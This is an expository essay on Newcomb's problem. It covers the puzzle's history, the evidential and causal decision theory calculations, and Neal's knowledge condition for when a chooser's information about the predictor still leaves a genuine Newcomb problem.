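# When a Newcomb problem is valid: what the chooser may know about the prediction

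## Newcomb's problem and the two rules of choice it sets against each other

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how a person should choose when she is unsure what each option will lead to. It involves two boxes of money, one of which a predictor has already filled or left empty based on its forecast of what she will choose. Two rules that agree about most ordinary decisions give opposite answers here, and more than fifty years of debate have not settled which is right. Many treatments assume, usually without saying so, that the chooser can treat the predictor's past success as a guide to her own case. Whether she can depends on what she knows about the predictor's method. If she knows too much, she may face an ordinary choice on which both rules agree.

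### The story and where it came from

The chooser sees a transparent box with $1,000 in it and an opaque box that contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and she keeps whatever she finds. Earlier, a predictor examined her and forecast what she would do. If it expected her to take only the opaque box, it put the million in that box. If it expected her to take both, it left the opaque box empty. Nothing she does now can change the contents. She knows all this, and she knows that the predictor has usually been right about other people, but she doesn't know what it predicted about her.

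| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the puzzle; the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* dates it to 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend, Martin David Kruskal of Princeton, at a cocktail party that Nozick later called "the most consequential party I have attended", according to Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and in 1969 published the first discussion of it, "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In his version both boxes were opaque, and he gave no figure for the predictor's success, saying only that the chooser has "enormous confidence" in it (Schmidtz and Wright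 2008, *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*).

Martin Gardner took up the puzzle in his *Scientific American* column in July 1973, and readers sent so many letters that Nozick agreed to go through them. Gardner printed the result in 1974 in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*. Of the first 148 letter-writers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four argued that no such predictor could exist, and five proposed ways to cheat. Nozick had found people dividing "almost evenly", with many on each side thinking the other half silly. He favoured taking both boxes, while Newcomb himself favoured taking one. Benford (2010), who worked with Newcomb, reports his view as "Why fight a God-like being?"

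### The two arguments

The case for taking one box rests on the predictor's record. If the chooser takes only the opaque box, the predictor very probably foresaw this and put the million there. If she takes both, it very probably foresaw that and left the opaque box empty. Past one-boxers nearly always got a million and past two-boxers a thousand, and she would surely rather be in the first group.

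Two-boxers start from the fact that the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. Two-boxing, the lower row of the table, pays $1,000 more in either column. Decision theorists call an option dominant when it does better than its rivals whatever the state of the world, so two-boxing is dominant here. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* adds a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and can signal to the chooser which option would pay her more. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or holds the million. The chooser therefore knows the advice in advance and can follow it even if she has no such friend.

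One-boxers often reply by asking why two-boxers are not rich if they are so rational. Two-boxers agree that one-boxers end up with more money. But the same textbook notes that business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, though buying a business-class ticket makes nobody rich. David Lewis, a two-boxer, wrote in *Why Aincha Rich* that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". On this view, a one-boxer who finds the million was choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who finds nothing in the opaque box was choosing between $0 and $1,000. Neither could by then change which pair of options she faced. Some two-boxers grant that a person who expects to meet the predictor should train herself beforehand to be a one-boxer, but still hold that taking one box is a mistake when she comes to choose.

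Another difficulty with the appeal to dominance is that it depends on how one draws the table. Schmidtz and Wright relabel the columns "predictor is correct" and "predictor is mistaken". One-boxing then pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither choice pays more in both columns. We therefore need a reason to use one table rather than the other.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. She reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she had better not study. Her mistake is to ignore that studying makes passing more likely. Dominance reasoning like hers is reliable only when the states in the columns do not depend on the act. A state can depend on an act in two senses: learning that somebody has performed the act may change the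 probability of the state, or the act may cause the state.

### Evidence without influence

The probability of X given Y, written P(X | Y), is the probability that both hold divided by the probability of Y:

P(X | Y) = P(X and Y) / P(Y)

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach illustrated correlation through a common cause with a travelling theatre troupe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives numbers for the example. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat at the same restaurants. One time in ten the food is tainted, and then each of them falls ill with probability 0.8. Otherwise each falls ill with probability 0.1. Each actor therefore has a 0.17 probability of being ill, and the probability that both are ill is 0.073. If the manager hears that the leading lady is ill, the probability that the leading man is also ill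 rises from 0.17 to 0.073/0.17, or about 0.43.

Her illness did nothing to him. The tainted food is a common cause, an earlier event that makes both illnesses more likely and so produces the correlation between them. Now suppose the manager already knows that the food was tainted. The probability that the leading man is ill is then 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 when news of the leading lady arrives. Reichenbach's term for this is screening off. A fact C screens off A from E when, given C, learning A makes no difference to the probability of E:

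P(E | A and C) = P(E | C)

A barometer works the same way. Falling mercury is a sign of a storm because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both, but anyone who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the mercury. Tampering with the barometer would not prevent the storm. A coin with an unknown bias is a simpler case. If it lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, though the first toss has no effect on the second.

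In Newcomb's problem, the natural candidate for a common cause is the chooser's state of mind, or some other feature of her, when she is examined. It influences her later choice, and the predictor bases its forecast on it. Her choice is then evidence about the contents of the opaque box but does not influence them.

Nozick used the following case to argue that such evidence should not guide a choice. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S, unlike T, carried a gene that causes both a tendency towards scholarly behaviour and a painful disease that kills people in their middle thirties. The man would somewhat prefer an academic career to one in professional baseball, but he reasons that if he becomes an academic, S is probably his father and he will probably die young, so he chooses baseball. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", since becoming a ballplayer cannot change who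 one's father is. He had earlier considered limiting the dominance principle to states whose probabilities do not vary with the act. Because of cases like this, he rejected that limit and asked instead whether the act influences the state.

He did not think the example settled Newcomb's problem by itself. He wrote in Gardner's column that whatever makes one case clear and the other hard might also be a reason to decide them differently, so anyone who offers the parallel must also explain why one case is clearer. That caution seems right, because many people who would never choose baseball on those grounds would take one box.

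### The two rules as formulas

Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) generalise the two sides of this dispute. Each assigns an act A an average of its possible payoffs, weighted by probability. If S ranges over the states that the act cannot affect (in this problem, the contents of the opaque box), the two averages are:

EDT: V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × payoff(A, S)

CDT: U(A) = Σ P(S) × payoff(A, S)

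EDT and CDT differ only in that EDT uses the probability of each state given the act, while CDT uses the state's unconditional probability. Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, says that a follower of EDT takes whichever act gives the best news about the world, and a follower of CDT takes whichever act does most to improve it. Lewis complained that EDT amounts to "managing the news" about matters over which one has no control. CDT has several formulations, all of which lead to two-boxing here. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter to Lewis that one weigh outcomes by the probability of conditionals such as "if she were to take one box, the prediction would have been one box", and Lewis later used hypotheses about what does and does not depend causally on the act.

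To apply EDT, one needs the predictor's accuracy, R, which is the probability of a correct prediction, measured separately among one-boxers and two-boxers and assumed equal for both. An overall success rate is not enough, because if 95 per cent of people took both boxes, a predictor that always forecast "both" would be right 95 per cent of the time but wrong about every one-boxer.

With R = 0.9, and the value of money proportional to its amount, EDT gives:

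V(one box) = 0.9 × 1,000,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

One-boxing wins by a wide margin. For CDT, let p be the chooser's probability, before she settles on an act, that the million is in the opaque box:

U(one box) = p × 1,000,000

U(both boxes) = p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000 = p × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of p, so she does not need to know p, and the comparison does not depend on R.

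### How good the predictor has to be

Since CDT leads to two-boxing at any accuracy, the rules conflict whenever EDT leads to one-boxing. That happens when

R × 1,000,000 > (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000

The right-hand side simplifies to 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000. Collecting the terms in R gives 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005, so a predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough to favor taking one box. At the threshold, the million has probability 0.5005 if she takes one box and 0.4995 if she takes both. That difference of a thousandth is worth $1,000, the amount in the transparent box. A smaller prize in the opaque box raises the threshold slightly. If the opaque box could hold only ten times as much as the transparent one, the threshold would be 0.55.

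Many of Gardner's correspondents found the same cutoff and saw no puzzle left, but Nozick still saw one. He held that the predictor had to be "almost certain" to be right, and he presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 everyone would take both boxes. Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, thinks many people would take one box even then. Both are guesses about behaviour, but under EDT the expected payoff at R = 0.6 is 600,000 for one box and 401,000 for both.

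Later writers have mostly assumed that the predictor's accuracy is well short of certainty. Schmidtz and Wright put it at 90 per cent, as do several of the writers Neal surveys. Gallow's version, in which an evil genius has already written the chooser a cheque, uses only 60 per cent. The lower figures are attractive in practice because nobody knows how to build a near-perfect predictor of human choices, whereas a moderately good one might need only statistics about people.

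A lower figure also makes it harder to ignore that such numbers, including the 0.9 in the calculation above, describe the predictor's success with other people. William Bamberger, an economist who wrote to Gardner, objected that one-boxers compute the average winnings of those who choose each way, when they should compute the alternatives open to a given individual. A defender of EDT can answer that the average is the best estimate for someone who knows nothing that sets her apart. But the chooser may know a good deal, and EDT requires her to use probabilities conditional on all of it as well as on her act.

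Schmidtz and Wright imagine the opaque box turning transparent. The predictor's record is as good as before, and one-boxers still average $900,000, but that average no longer matters to a chooser who can see whether the box holds money, and she would take both boxes. A chooser might also learn something about the contents less directly, from knowing which question the predictor asked her or how people like her usually choose. Neal therefore requires that, in a genuine Newcomb problem, nothing the chooser knows should change the probability of a correct prediction, whichever choice she makes.

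## The conditions a set-up must meet

This requirement is one of thirteen conditions Neal sets for a genuine Newcomb problem. He regards nearly all of them as uncontroversial, though earlier writers seldom stated some of them explicitly. Most describe the examination, the boxes and the people taking part. Two concern probabilities, and these mainly determine whether EDT and CDT disagree.

### The story and the people in it

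The chooser must go into a room to deliberate only after the predictor has acted, and she must have as much time and paper as she wants. Neal insists on ample time because any thinking she did earlier might have influenced the prediction, and so helped cause what is in the box. He therefore rejects versions that give her too little time. Slezak suggested in 2013 that a predictor might read a decision from brain waves some 350 to 400 milliseconds before the chooser became aware of it, which leaves her no time to think. Schmidt's 1998 version gives her one minute, which Neal also considers too short.

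Once the predictor has set up the boxes, nobody can change their contents. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see directly into the future, which Nozick also ruled out. Together with the order of events, these conditions ensure causal independence, meaning that nothing the chooser does while choosing can affect what is in the opaque box.

The chooser may arrive with an opinion, but she must be free to reconsider and change it. Neal means "free" in the everyday sense, which does not require that her choice be undetermined. Some philosophers doubt that she has even this much freedom. Spohn (2011) treats the decision as already made when the predictor acts, even if the chooser has never heard of the problem, because thinking it over will only reveal a view she already held latently. Mackie (1977) thought it pointless to ask what she should do if her earlier character settles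 her choice, though he softened this view for cases where character and choice are less tightly linked. Neal replies to Spohn that people do reconsider their views and sometimes reach quite different ones. A predictor can still have an accuracy of 0.7 or 0.9, since it needs only to foresee what most people will eventually decide.

The pool of choosers must include some who will take one box, some who will take both, and some who think carefully. It cannot consist entirely of perfectly rational people, because they would all make the same choice, whichever choice is rational, and the predictor would need no skill. Much of a real predictor's success would presumably come from recognizing which method of deciding, good or bad, each person will use.

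The chooser must believe the description of the set-up, including the figure for R, on evidence good enough that she ignores the chance of being wrong. She may know something about how the predictor works, but she must not know what it predicted about her. Neal asks that these conditions hold for most people, so a few deluded or eccentric participants do not make the set-up invalid. The conditions must hold in particular for people who actually follow EDT or CDT, since the problem is supposed to test those rules.

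Finally, she cares only about the money she gets from this one episode, and she values it in proportion to its amount. The proportionality is a convenience, because one could adjust the prizes for someone who values a second thousand less than the first. The restriction to a single episode matters more, because a chooser who expected to play again might take one box now so that the predictor would expect her to do the same next time. CDT could then recommend one-boxing on ordinary causal grounds, and the disagreement with EDT would disappear.

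### Accuracy overall and accuracy for each choice

Popular statements of the problem tend to say only that the predictor is nearly always right. According to Neal, Levi's *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975) takes this to mean that, across all choosers, a prediction has a high probability of being correct. Levi concluded that the problem then has no determinate solution, because applying EDT requires knowing how often the predictor is right about people who make each choice.

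A predictor can be highly accurate without making EDT and CDT disagree. Suppose a predictor always forecasts "both", and that of the 1,000 people who have faced it, 990 took both boxes and 10 took one. It has been right 99 per cent of the time, but it has never put a million dollars in a box. The evidential difference, d, is the probability of the million if the chooser takes one box minus its probability if she takes both, given whatever else she knows. Here both probabilities are zero, so d = 0. EDT assigns a value of zero to one-boxing and $1,000 to two-boxing, so it recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does.

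Suppose the same crowd faces a different predictor, which is right about 980 of the 990 two-boxers and 9 of the 10 one-boxers. Its overall record is 98.9 per cent, slightly worse than before. But nine in ten one-boxers found the million, compared with about one in a hundred two-boxers, so d is about 0.89. Under EDT, one-boxing is now worth $900,000 and two-boxing roughly $11,000. Someone who knew only that the predictor was right about 99 per cent of the time could not tell which of these situations she was in.

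Neal quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who once made this assumption about the predictor. When Stalnaker first heard the problem, he thought it obvious that one should take both boxes. He supposed that almost everyone would, so a predictor could be about 90 per cent accurate by predicting that choice for everyone. There would have been no puzzle if he had been right, but he later acknowledged that he was wrong about how people choose.

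Levi's complaint about the wording is fair, but measuring accuracy separately for each choice, as Neal does with R, fixes the wording. The figure then reflects the predictor's skill, regardless of how popular each choice is. Neal assumes the two accuracies are equal, mostly for simplicity, but does not think they have to be exactly equal.

### The knowledge condition

R describes the predictor's success with people in general. If an outside observer has seen the predictor's record and knows nothing about a person except that she has just taken one box, the observer should give probability R to the prediction being correct.

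The person herself knows far more. She knows where she lives, what she has studied and whether she has a headache. She knows which way she leaned at first and which arguments she has remembered since. Perhaps she knows something about the predictor's method. All of this, together with the description of the set-up, makes up her background knowledge, B. Neal's knowledge condition says that, in her own rational judgement,

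P(correct | one box and B) = P(correct | both boxes and B) = R

The condition allows the chooser to know a great deal about herself, provided that none of it changes the probability of a correct prediction, given her choice. Others had seen the need for a similar condition. In 1981, Ellery Eells separated beliefs about a randomly selected participant from beliefs about the particular person who is deciding, and held that decisions should rest on the second kind. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, wrote in 2014 that anyone facing the problem has "no evidence that relevantly distinguishes him now" from the others who face it. Neal's version has the advantage of specifying which probability must stay fixed.

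No real chooser could satisfy an exact equality, so Neal allows both probabilities to lie within a small distance ε of R. He also considers a weaker condition for people who let a coin or other random process decide for them.

EDT needs the knowledge condition before it can make any use of the predictor's record. The reasoning, for one-boxing, runs as follows:

her P(million | one box and B)
= her P(correct | one box and B)
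= R
= the observer's P(correct | one box)

If she takes one box, the prediction is correct exactly when the box contains a million dollars, which gives the first equality. The second follows from the knowledge condition, and the third from the definition of R. Without the second equality, nothing connects her own chance of finding the million with how past one-boxers fared. The $900,000 that EDT calculates at R = 0.9 would then be an average of other people's winnings, which was Bamberger's complaint in his letter to Gardner. A defender of EDT has to assume the knowledge condition to answer him.

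CDT needs no such assumption, because its case for two-boxing holds whatever the probability of the million. Gallow makes a similar point against Reuben Stern, who suggests that the two theories really disagree about the nature of choice, and in particular about whether a person's decision could be unpredictable. Gallow replies that this question matters only to EDT, because a follower of CDT will take the extra money whether or not anyone can predict that choice. So if the knowledge condition fails, only EDT's advice can change.

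Several things follow from the condition. If the chooser takes both boxes, a correct prediction means an empty opaque box, so the million is there only if the predictor has made a mistake. Therefore:

P(million | one box and B) = R

P(million | both boxes and B) = 1 − R

d = R − (1 − R) = 2R − 1

At R = 0.9 the evidential difference is 0.8, and at R = 0.6 it is 0.2. It falls to zero only at R = 0.5, when the predictor does no better than chance.

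In a Newcomb problem, the prediction has the same probability R of being correct whether the chooser takes one box or both. The probability of the million therefore depends on her choice, because a correct prediction puts the money in the box if she takes one and keeps it out if she takes both. If she learns something that makes the probability of the million p whichever she chooses, the prediction is correct with probability p if she takes one box and 1 − p if she takes both. These probabilities cannot both equal R unless R is one half, so she no longer faces a Newcomb problem, even though the contents of the box are just as fixed as before and the predictor's public record is just as good.

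The condition also limits how confident she can be about the contents before she chooses. Let a be the probability she gives to taking one box. Averaging over her two possible choices,

P(million | B) = a × R + (1 − a) × (1 − R) = (1 − R) + a × (2R − 1)

Since a lies between 0 and 1, the result lies between 1 − R and R. With R = 0.9 it must fall between 0.1 and 0.9, and it is 0.5 if she is evenly undecided. Someone who is 95 per cent sure that the million is there, or that it is not, cannot be in a valid problem with that predictor. With R = 0.6 the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6, so even modest information about the contents would take her outside it. Weaker predictors may be easier to build, but their choosers must know less about what was predicted.

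A probability inside the range does not by itself show that the set-up is valid. If she learned that the predictor had tossed a coin in her case, her probability for the million would be well inside the range, but it would be 0.5 whichever choice she made.

### How large the difference must be

The two rules can conflict even when the knowledge condition fails. Let m₁ be the chooser's probability for the million if she takes one box, and m₂ her probability for it if she takes both, each given everything she knows. EDT values the options at

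V(one box) = 1,000,000 × m₁

V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × m₂ + 1,000

Subtracting the second from the first gives

V(one box) − V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × (m₁ − m₂) − 1,000 = 1,000,000 × d − 1,000

This is positive exactly when d > 0.001. Given causal independence, CDT recommends two-boxing whatever the value of d, so the rules give different recommendations under the same condition. Only the difference between m₁ and m₂ matters. When the knowledge condition holds exactly, d = 2R − 1, and the test becomes the familiar R > 0.5005.

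If the chooser thinks the prediction is correct with probability R₁ given one-boxing and R₂ given two-boxing, then m₁ = R₁ and m₂ = 1 − R₂, so d = R₁ + R₂ − 1. A predictor whose forecast is unrelated to the chooser always has R₁ + R₂ = 1, and so d = 0, whether it predicts two-boxing every time or picks at random.

| Situation | Correct if she takes one | Correct if she takes both | d | EDT's margin for one-boxing |
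|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge condition holds, R = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | $799,000 |
| Unequal accuracies | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | $399,000 |
| Opaque box nearly always empty | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.01 | $9,000 |
| Predictor always says "both" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| Chooser can see the million | 1 | 0 | 0 | −$1,000 |

The second case fails the knowledge condition but seems hardly any worse as a Newcomb problem. The third fails it by a wide margin. The chooser is almost certain that the opaque box is empty, whatever she does, yet under EDT she should still take only that box, because its expected payoff is $50,000, compared with $41,000 for taking both.

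The same algebra shows how large Neal's ε can be. If both probabilities of a correct prediction are at least R − ε, then d is at least 2(R − ε) − 1, and the two rules still conflict as long as ε is less than R − 0.5005. That limit is almost 0.2 when R = 0.7, but less than 0.01 when R = 0.51. In the second case, the rules could agree for a chooser who has even a slight reason to doubt that the record applies to her.

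### Whether the story leaves the probabilities open

Wolpert and Benford, in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2018), have a more radical complaint than Levi's. They argue that the usual wording does not settle how the choice and the prediction are related as a matter of probability, and that one-boxers and two-boxers settle it in incompatible ways. They call the two reasoners Fearful and Realist. Fearful assumes that the predictor controls the probability of each prediction given each choice, while the chooser controls only how likely she is to make each choice:

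P(choice and prediction) = P(prediction | choice) × P(choice)

If the predictor is good enough, the best plan under this arrangement is to take one box. Realist assumes that the chooser can set the probabilities of her choice without regard to what was predicted:

P(choice and prediction) = P(choice) × P(prediction)

Under this arrangement she should take both boxes. Wolpert and Benford prove that nobody can play both games at once. If the predictor is right with the same probability, above one half, about each choice, then the choice can be independent of the prediction only if the chooser is certain to make one particular choice. They conclude that Newcomb's question treats two different games as one, each with a definite answer. Later writers who take this approach say that the original story lacks causal information, and that adding it leaves a single rational choice.

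The mathematics is correct. Independence is symmetric, so if the prediction carries no information about the choice, the choice carries none about the prediction, and d is zero. But Neal objects that Realist's game is not Newcomb's problem, because it omits the problem's defining feature, a predictor with some skill. Two-boxers can keep that feature, because a choice with no *causal* effect on the prediction can still be strongly correlated with it. CDT leaves the correlation out of its calculation by using unconditional probabilities, and Neal quotes Lewis insisting on their use.

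An example supports him. In it, a chooser is evenly undecided, and the knowledge condition holds for her with R = 0.9. She gives probability 0.45 to taking one box as predicted, 0.45 to taking both as predicted, and 0.05 to each of the two possible mistaken predictions. Under EDT, these four numbers give an expected value of $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. They also put the overall probability of the million at 0.5, so under CDT the expected values are $500,000 for one-boxing and $501,000 for two-boxing. Both recommendations follow from the same probabilities, so the disagreement cannot come from each side having assumed different ones.

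Wolpert and Benford also point out that their analysis has no time variable, so it would be unchanged if the "prediction" came after the choice, or even if the predictor simply watched what the chooser did. The timing matters to a follower of CDT, because if the predictor filled the box after watching her choose, her choice would affect what went into it, and CDT would recommend taking only one box. In the story, however, the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. As Levi saw, the looser wordings leave out the predictor's accuracy for each choice. They also leave out whether that accuracy holds for a person who knows what this chooser knows.

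### Rival definitions

Philosophers disagree about which decisions to call Newcomb problems, even when the probabilities meet the requirements. Gallow, reviewing the 2018 volume of essays that Ahmed edited, found that contributors used the name for different decisions, often without mentioning the difference.

James Joyce, a leading defender of CDT, gives five conditions in that volume. Under the first, every possible act has its own type of brain state, and the chooser is certain that she will perform an act if and only if she was in the matching state when the predictor examined her. The second ties the prediction to that state. Neal matches the remaining three to conditions of his own: the order of prediction and filling, the predictor's accuracy together with the chooser's knowledge of it, and her freedom to reconsider. He rejects the first two, arguing that they restrict how the predictor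 works for no good reason and that a link with brain states would not be enough for highly reliable prediction. Joyce's first condition excludes some choosers who could easily satisfy the knowledge condition. For example, a predictor might do well from age, school grades and place of birth, while the chooser reasonably thinks that a stray thought during her deliberations could lead her to choose either way. The condition also excludes anyone who accepts Stern's suggestion that a person who decides to two-box should suspect that she is unpredictable.

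José Luis Bermúdez, another contributor, counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT recommend different choices. Ahmed also called such a conflict essential in his 2014 book, and Neal intends his own conditions to produce one. Joyce's conditions also imply a conflict, although Gallow notes that Joyce's definition and Bermúdez's are logically independent.

A definition that mentions the two theories is awkward because people disagree about what the theories recommend. Huw Price and Yang Liu, also in the volume, argue that the chooser should regard her act as causing the earlier prediction, in which case CDT favours one-boxing too. The case they call Newcomb's problem therefore doesn't count as one by Joyce's or Bermúdez's standards. Whether the theories conflict also depends on the prizes. If the transparent box holds $100,000, EDT recommends one-boxing only when d exceeds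 0.1. Changing the prizes could therefore change whether the chooser faces a Newcomb problem, even if the predictor and what she knows about the prediction stay the same.

The knowledge condition has neither drawback, but it is too strict as a definition. It would exclude the chooser who faces accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, although she clearly faces Newcomb's question. It seems better to require only causal independence and a value of d, given all she knows, that is large enough for the prizes on offer. The knowledge condition then has the narrower role of entitling her to calculate d from the predictor's advertised accuracy. However, the looser definition also includes the chooser whose opaque box is nearly always empty. Ninety-five one-boxers in a hundred would leave that game with nothing, while every two-boxer would leave with at least $1,000, so the usual challenge to two-boxers, "Why aren't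 you rich?", would be odd there. EDT and CDT still recommend different choices in such a case, but one-boxing has lost most of its appeal.

Either way, d has to be a number that a rational person could have, and Bermúdez doubts that it ever is. Gallow mentions the example of a Calvinist who believes that God settled long ago whether she is destined for heaven, and that resisting temptation is a sign that she is. Each temptation therefore looks like a small Newcomb problem. Bermúdez does not deny that people face choices like this, but he argues that in realistic cases the person can first gather whatever information is available about what is already settled, after which the act tells her nothing new. The probability of each state given the act then equals its probability without the act, so d is zero and EDT agrees with CDT. Spencer writes in *Newcomb's Problem*, another review of the volume,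 that Bermúdez thinks an ideal agent could not face a Newcomb problem, whereas the other contributors argue or assume that such problems are possible.

Ahmed thought the original story was science fiction that "never has faced and never will face any real person". Bermúdez ends his essay by challenging anyone who disagrees to describe a decision problem in full and explain how a rational chooser could arrive at the conditional probabilities it requires. Neal takes up the challenge with predictors that rely on ordinary statistics about groups of people. How well he meets it depends on how much his choosers can learn about the prediction method before their own choice stops giving them evidence about what is in the box.

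## Learning what the prediction was based on: the one-question interview and the gene test

A chooser can learn too much about the prediction method from a single remark. In *The philosopher's paradox*, Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) defend one-boxing and introduce Newcomb's problem as a television game show in which the two-boxer looks foolish. Neal replies that their two-boxer is not facing Newcomb's problem.

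### What the philosophy student can work out

An oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants before the show and fills the opaque box or leaves it empty. Her predictions are right 99 per cent of the time. The first contestant, a single working parent, takes one box because most people who do so win the million, and she wins it. The next is a graduate student in philosophy, whose classmates have been scoffing at the parent for passing up $1,000. When the host asks whether Cassandra brought up her studies, the student says it was "the only question she asked me", and the host grimaces. The student takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves mumbling that she would have got nothing if she had taken it alone.

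She is right about that, and she could have said so before she chose. Cassandra asked only whether she studies philosophy, so the prediction must rest on that fact. The student knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, and her classmates have just reminded her. Cassandra's record implies that she knows this too, so she will have predicted two-boxing for any philosophy student. The opaque box is therefore empty, even if this student takes only that one.

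Cassandra's record gives her no reason to think otherwise, even if it is equally good for both choices. Suppose 10,000 people have played, with these results:

| | Took one box | Cassandra was right | Took both boxes | Cassandra was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy students | 50 | 0 | 950 | 950 |
| Everyone else | 4,950 | 4,950 | 4,050 | 4,000 |
| All players | 5,000 | 4,950 | 5,000 | 4,950 |

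The prediction is 99 per cent accurate among both one-boxers and two-boxers. An observer who sees the student take one box but doesn't know what she studies should be 99 per cent confident that she has won the million. The student knows what she studies, so she should assign this a probability of zero. Given what she knows, EDT assigns a value of $0 to taking one box and $1,000 to taking both, so it recommends taking both, as CDT does.

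This diagnosis holds only if Cassandra based her prediction on the student's answer alone. An interviewer also notices tone of voice and hesitation, which might occasionally help her pick out a student who is going to take one box. Even rare successes would be enough to make a difference. If two in every thousand one-boxing students found the million, and two-boxing students never did, one box would be worth $2,000 to a follower of EDT and both boxes $1,000. The two rules agree only if a student's choice carries almost no information about the contents beyond what her answer already gives, and in the story as told it carries none.

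### Knowing the group and the rule

The same thing happens when the box is probably full. Suppose a predictor sorts people into groups and predicts one-boxing for each member of a group with some probability p, using a random device where p is neither 0 nor 1. (A predictor may have to randomize in this way to be equally accurate about both choices.) If the chooser knows what the groups are, which one she belongs to and the value of p for that group, Neal shows that

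P(million | one box and B) = P(million | both boxes and B) = p

Once she has taken her group into account, the only thing left that could affect the prediction is the random device, which has no connection with her deliberations. Her group screens off her choice from the contents of the box. The evidential difference d is then p − p = 0, and EDT gives

V(one box) = 1,000,000 × p

V(both boxes) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000

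CDT also assigns these values. A chooser from a group with p = 0.9 can expect to find the million, and under both rules she should take the extra thousand as well. This kind of situation fails the knowledge condition, except in the trivial case where p and R are both one half.

She does not need to know how large the groups are or how their members usually choose. The philosophy student knows how her group chooses and works out p from that. If Cassandra had predicted one-boxing for a random tenth of the philosophy students, about 95 of the 950 two-boxers among them would have found the million, but in the table above she makes only 50 mistakes about two-boxers. So p can be at most 50/950, or roughly 0.05. The student cannot narrow p down further from these figures, but she doesn't need to, because she already knows how philosophy students choose and so learns nothing more from her own choice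 about how Cassandra treats them.

Neal repairs the story by taking that knowledge away. His student has only just started in philosophy, and her classmates keep their opinions to themselves. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that nine in ten philosophy students take one box, in which case Cassandra fills the box for all of them, and that nine in ten take both, in which case she fills it for none. If the student regards herself as typical, taking one box is evidence that she belongs to a one-boxing crowd:

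P(million | one box and B) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

By the same reasoning, the probability is 0.1 if she takes both, so d = 0.8 and the rules conflict again. Cassandra's method has not changed. In each case, the student's probability for the million is the value she expects p to have, and her choice can change that expectation only while she is unsure of p. She must also see herself as typical, but Neal's student, a former military intelligence officer, might not.

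### Two transparent boxes

Neal compares the original story to the version with two transparent boxes, where most followers of either EDT or CDT would take both boxes. Neal mentions that some people who follow neither rule, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, would still take only one.

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two early defenders of CDT, described a similar game in which the chooser opens the opaque box first and then decides whether to take the thousand. They meant it to show that the original game rewards irrationality. Viger and colleagues answer that the game cannot keep Cassandra's accuracy fixed, because the chooser can now react to what she finds. She has four policies open to her:

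| Policy | If the million is there | If the box is empty | Can the prediction be right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave the thousand | $1,000,000 | $0 | Yes, if Cassandra predicts one box |
| Always take the thousand | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | Yes, if Cassandra predicts both |
| Take it only if the box is empty | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | Always right |
| Take it only if the million is there | $1,001,000 | $0 | Always wrong |

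Nobody can predict a person who follows the last policy, whom they call a defier. They conclude that the game is inconsistent with a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time. Neal agrees that such versions are not entirely coherent, and adds that the prediction now causally affects the choice, unlike in the standard problem. The difficulty seems manageable if defiers are rare, since Cassandra could get them wrong and still be right 99 per cent of the time. Viger and colleagues consider this possibility too, and say that always leaving the thousand would still be the best policy because it makes the million most likely to be there. That is a reason to have the policy before Cassandra makes her prediction, but it is less clearly a reason for somebody who can already see the million to leave the thousand.

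The philosophy student is in nearly the same position, except that she has inferred what is in the box instead of looking. She too could defy Cassandra by taking one box out of spite, which would barely lower Cassandra's success rate.

### Coherence and the golf swing

Viger and colleagues base their case for one-boxing on two premises rather than on the game show. The first is that a person is rational when her beliefs, desires and intentions mostly fit together, and that a decision is rational only if it fits with them too. The second is that Cassandra's success is no accident. If so, there must be signs at the time of the interview of what a contestant will choose, and a causal chain from her state of mind then to her choice. Her psychological make-up is a common cause of her choice and of the contents of the box. They argue that because the two are not independent, the dominance argument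 for two-boxing fails and she should take one box.

Viger and colleagues compare the decision to a golf swing. The ball has left the club before the follow-through begins, yet golfers cannot hit well without one. A golfer with an injured shoulder might plan to stop her swing at impact, reasoning that the follow-through can't affect the ball. They expect her to keep hitting bad shots, because the parts of a swing are not separate acts. They likewise treat everything from the interview to the final choice as one process.

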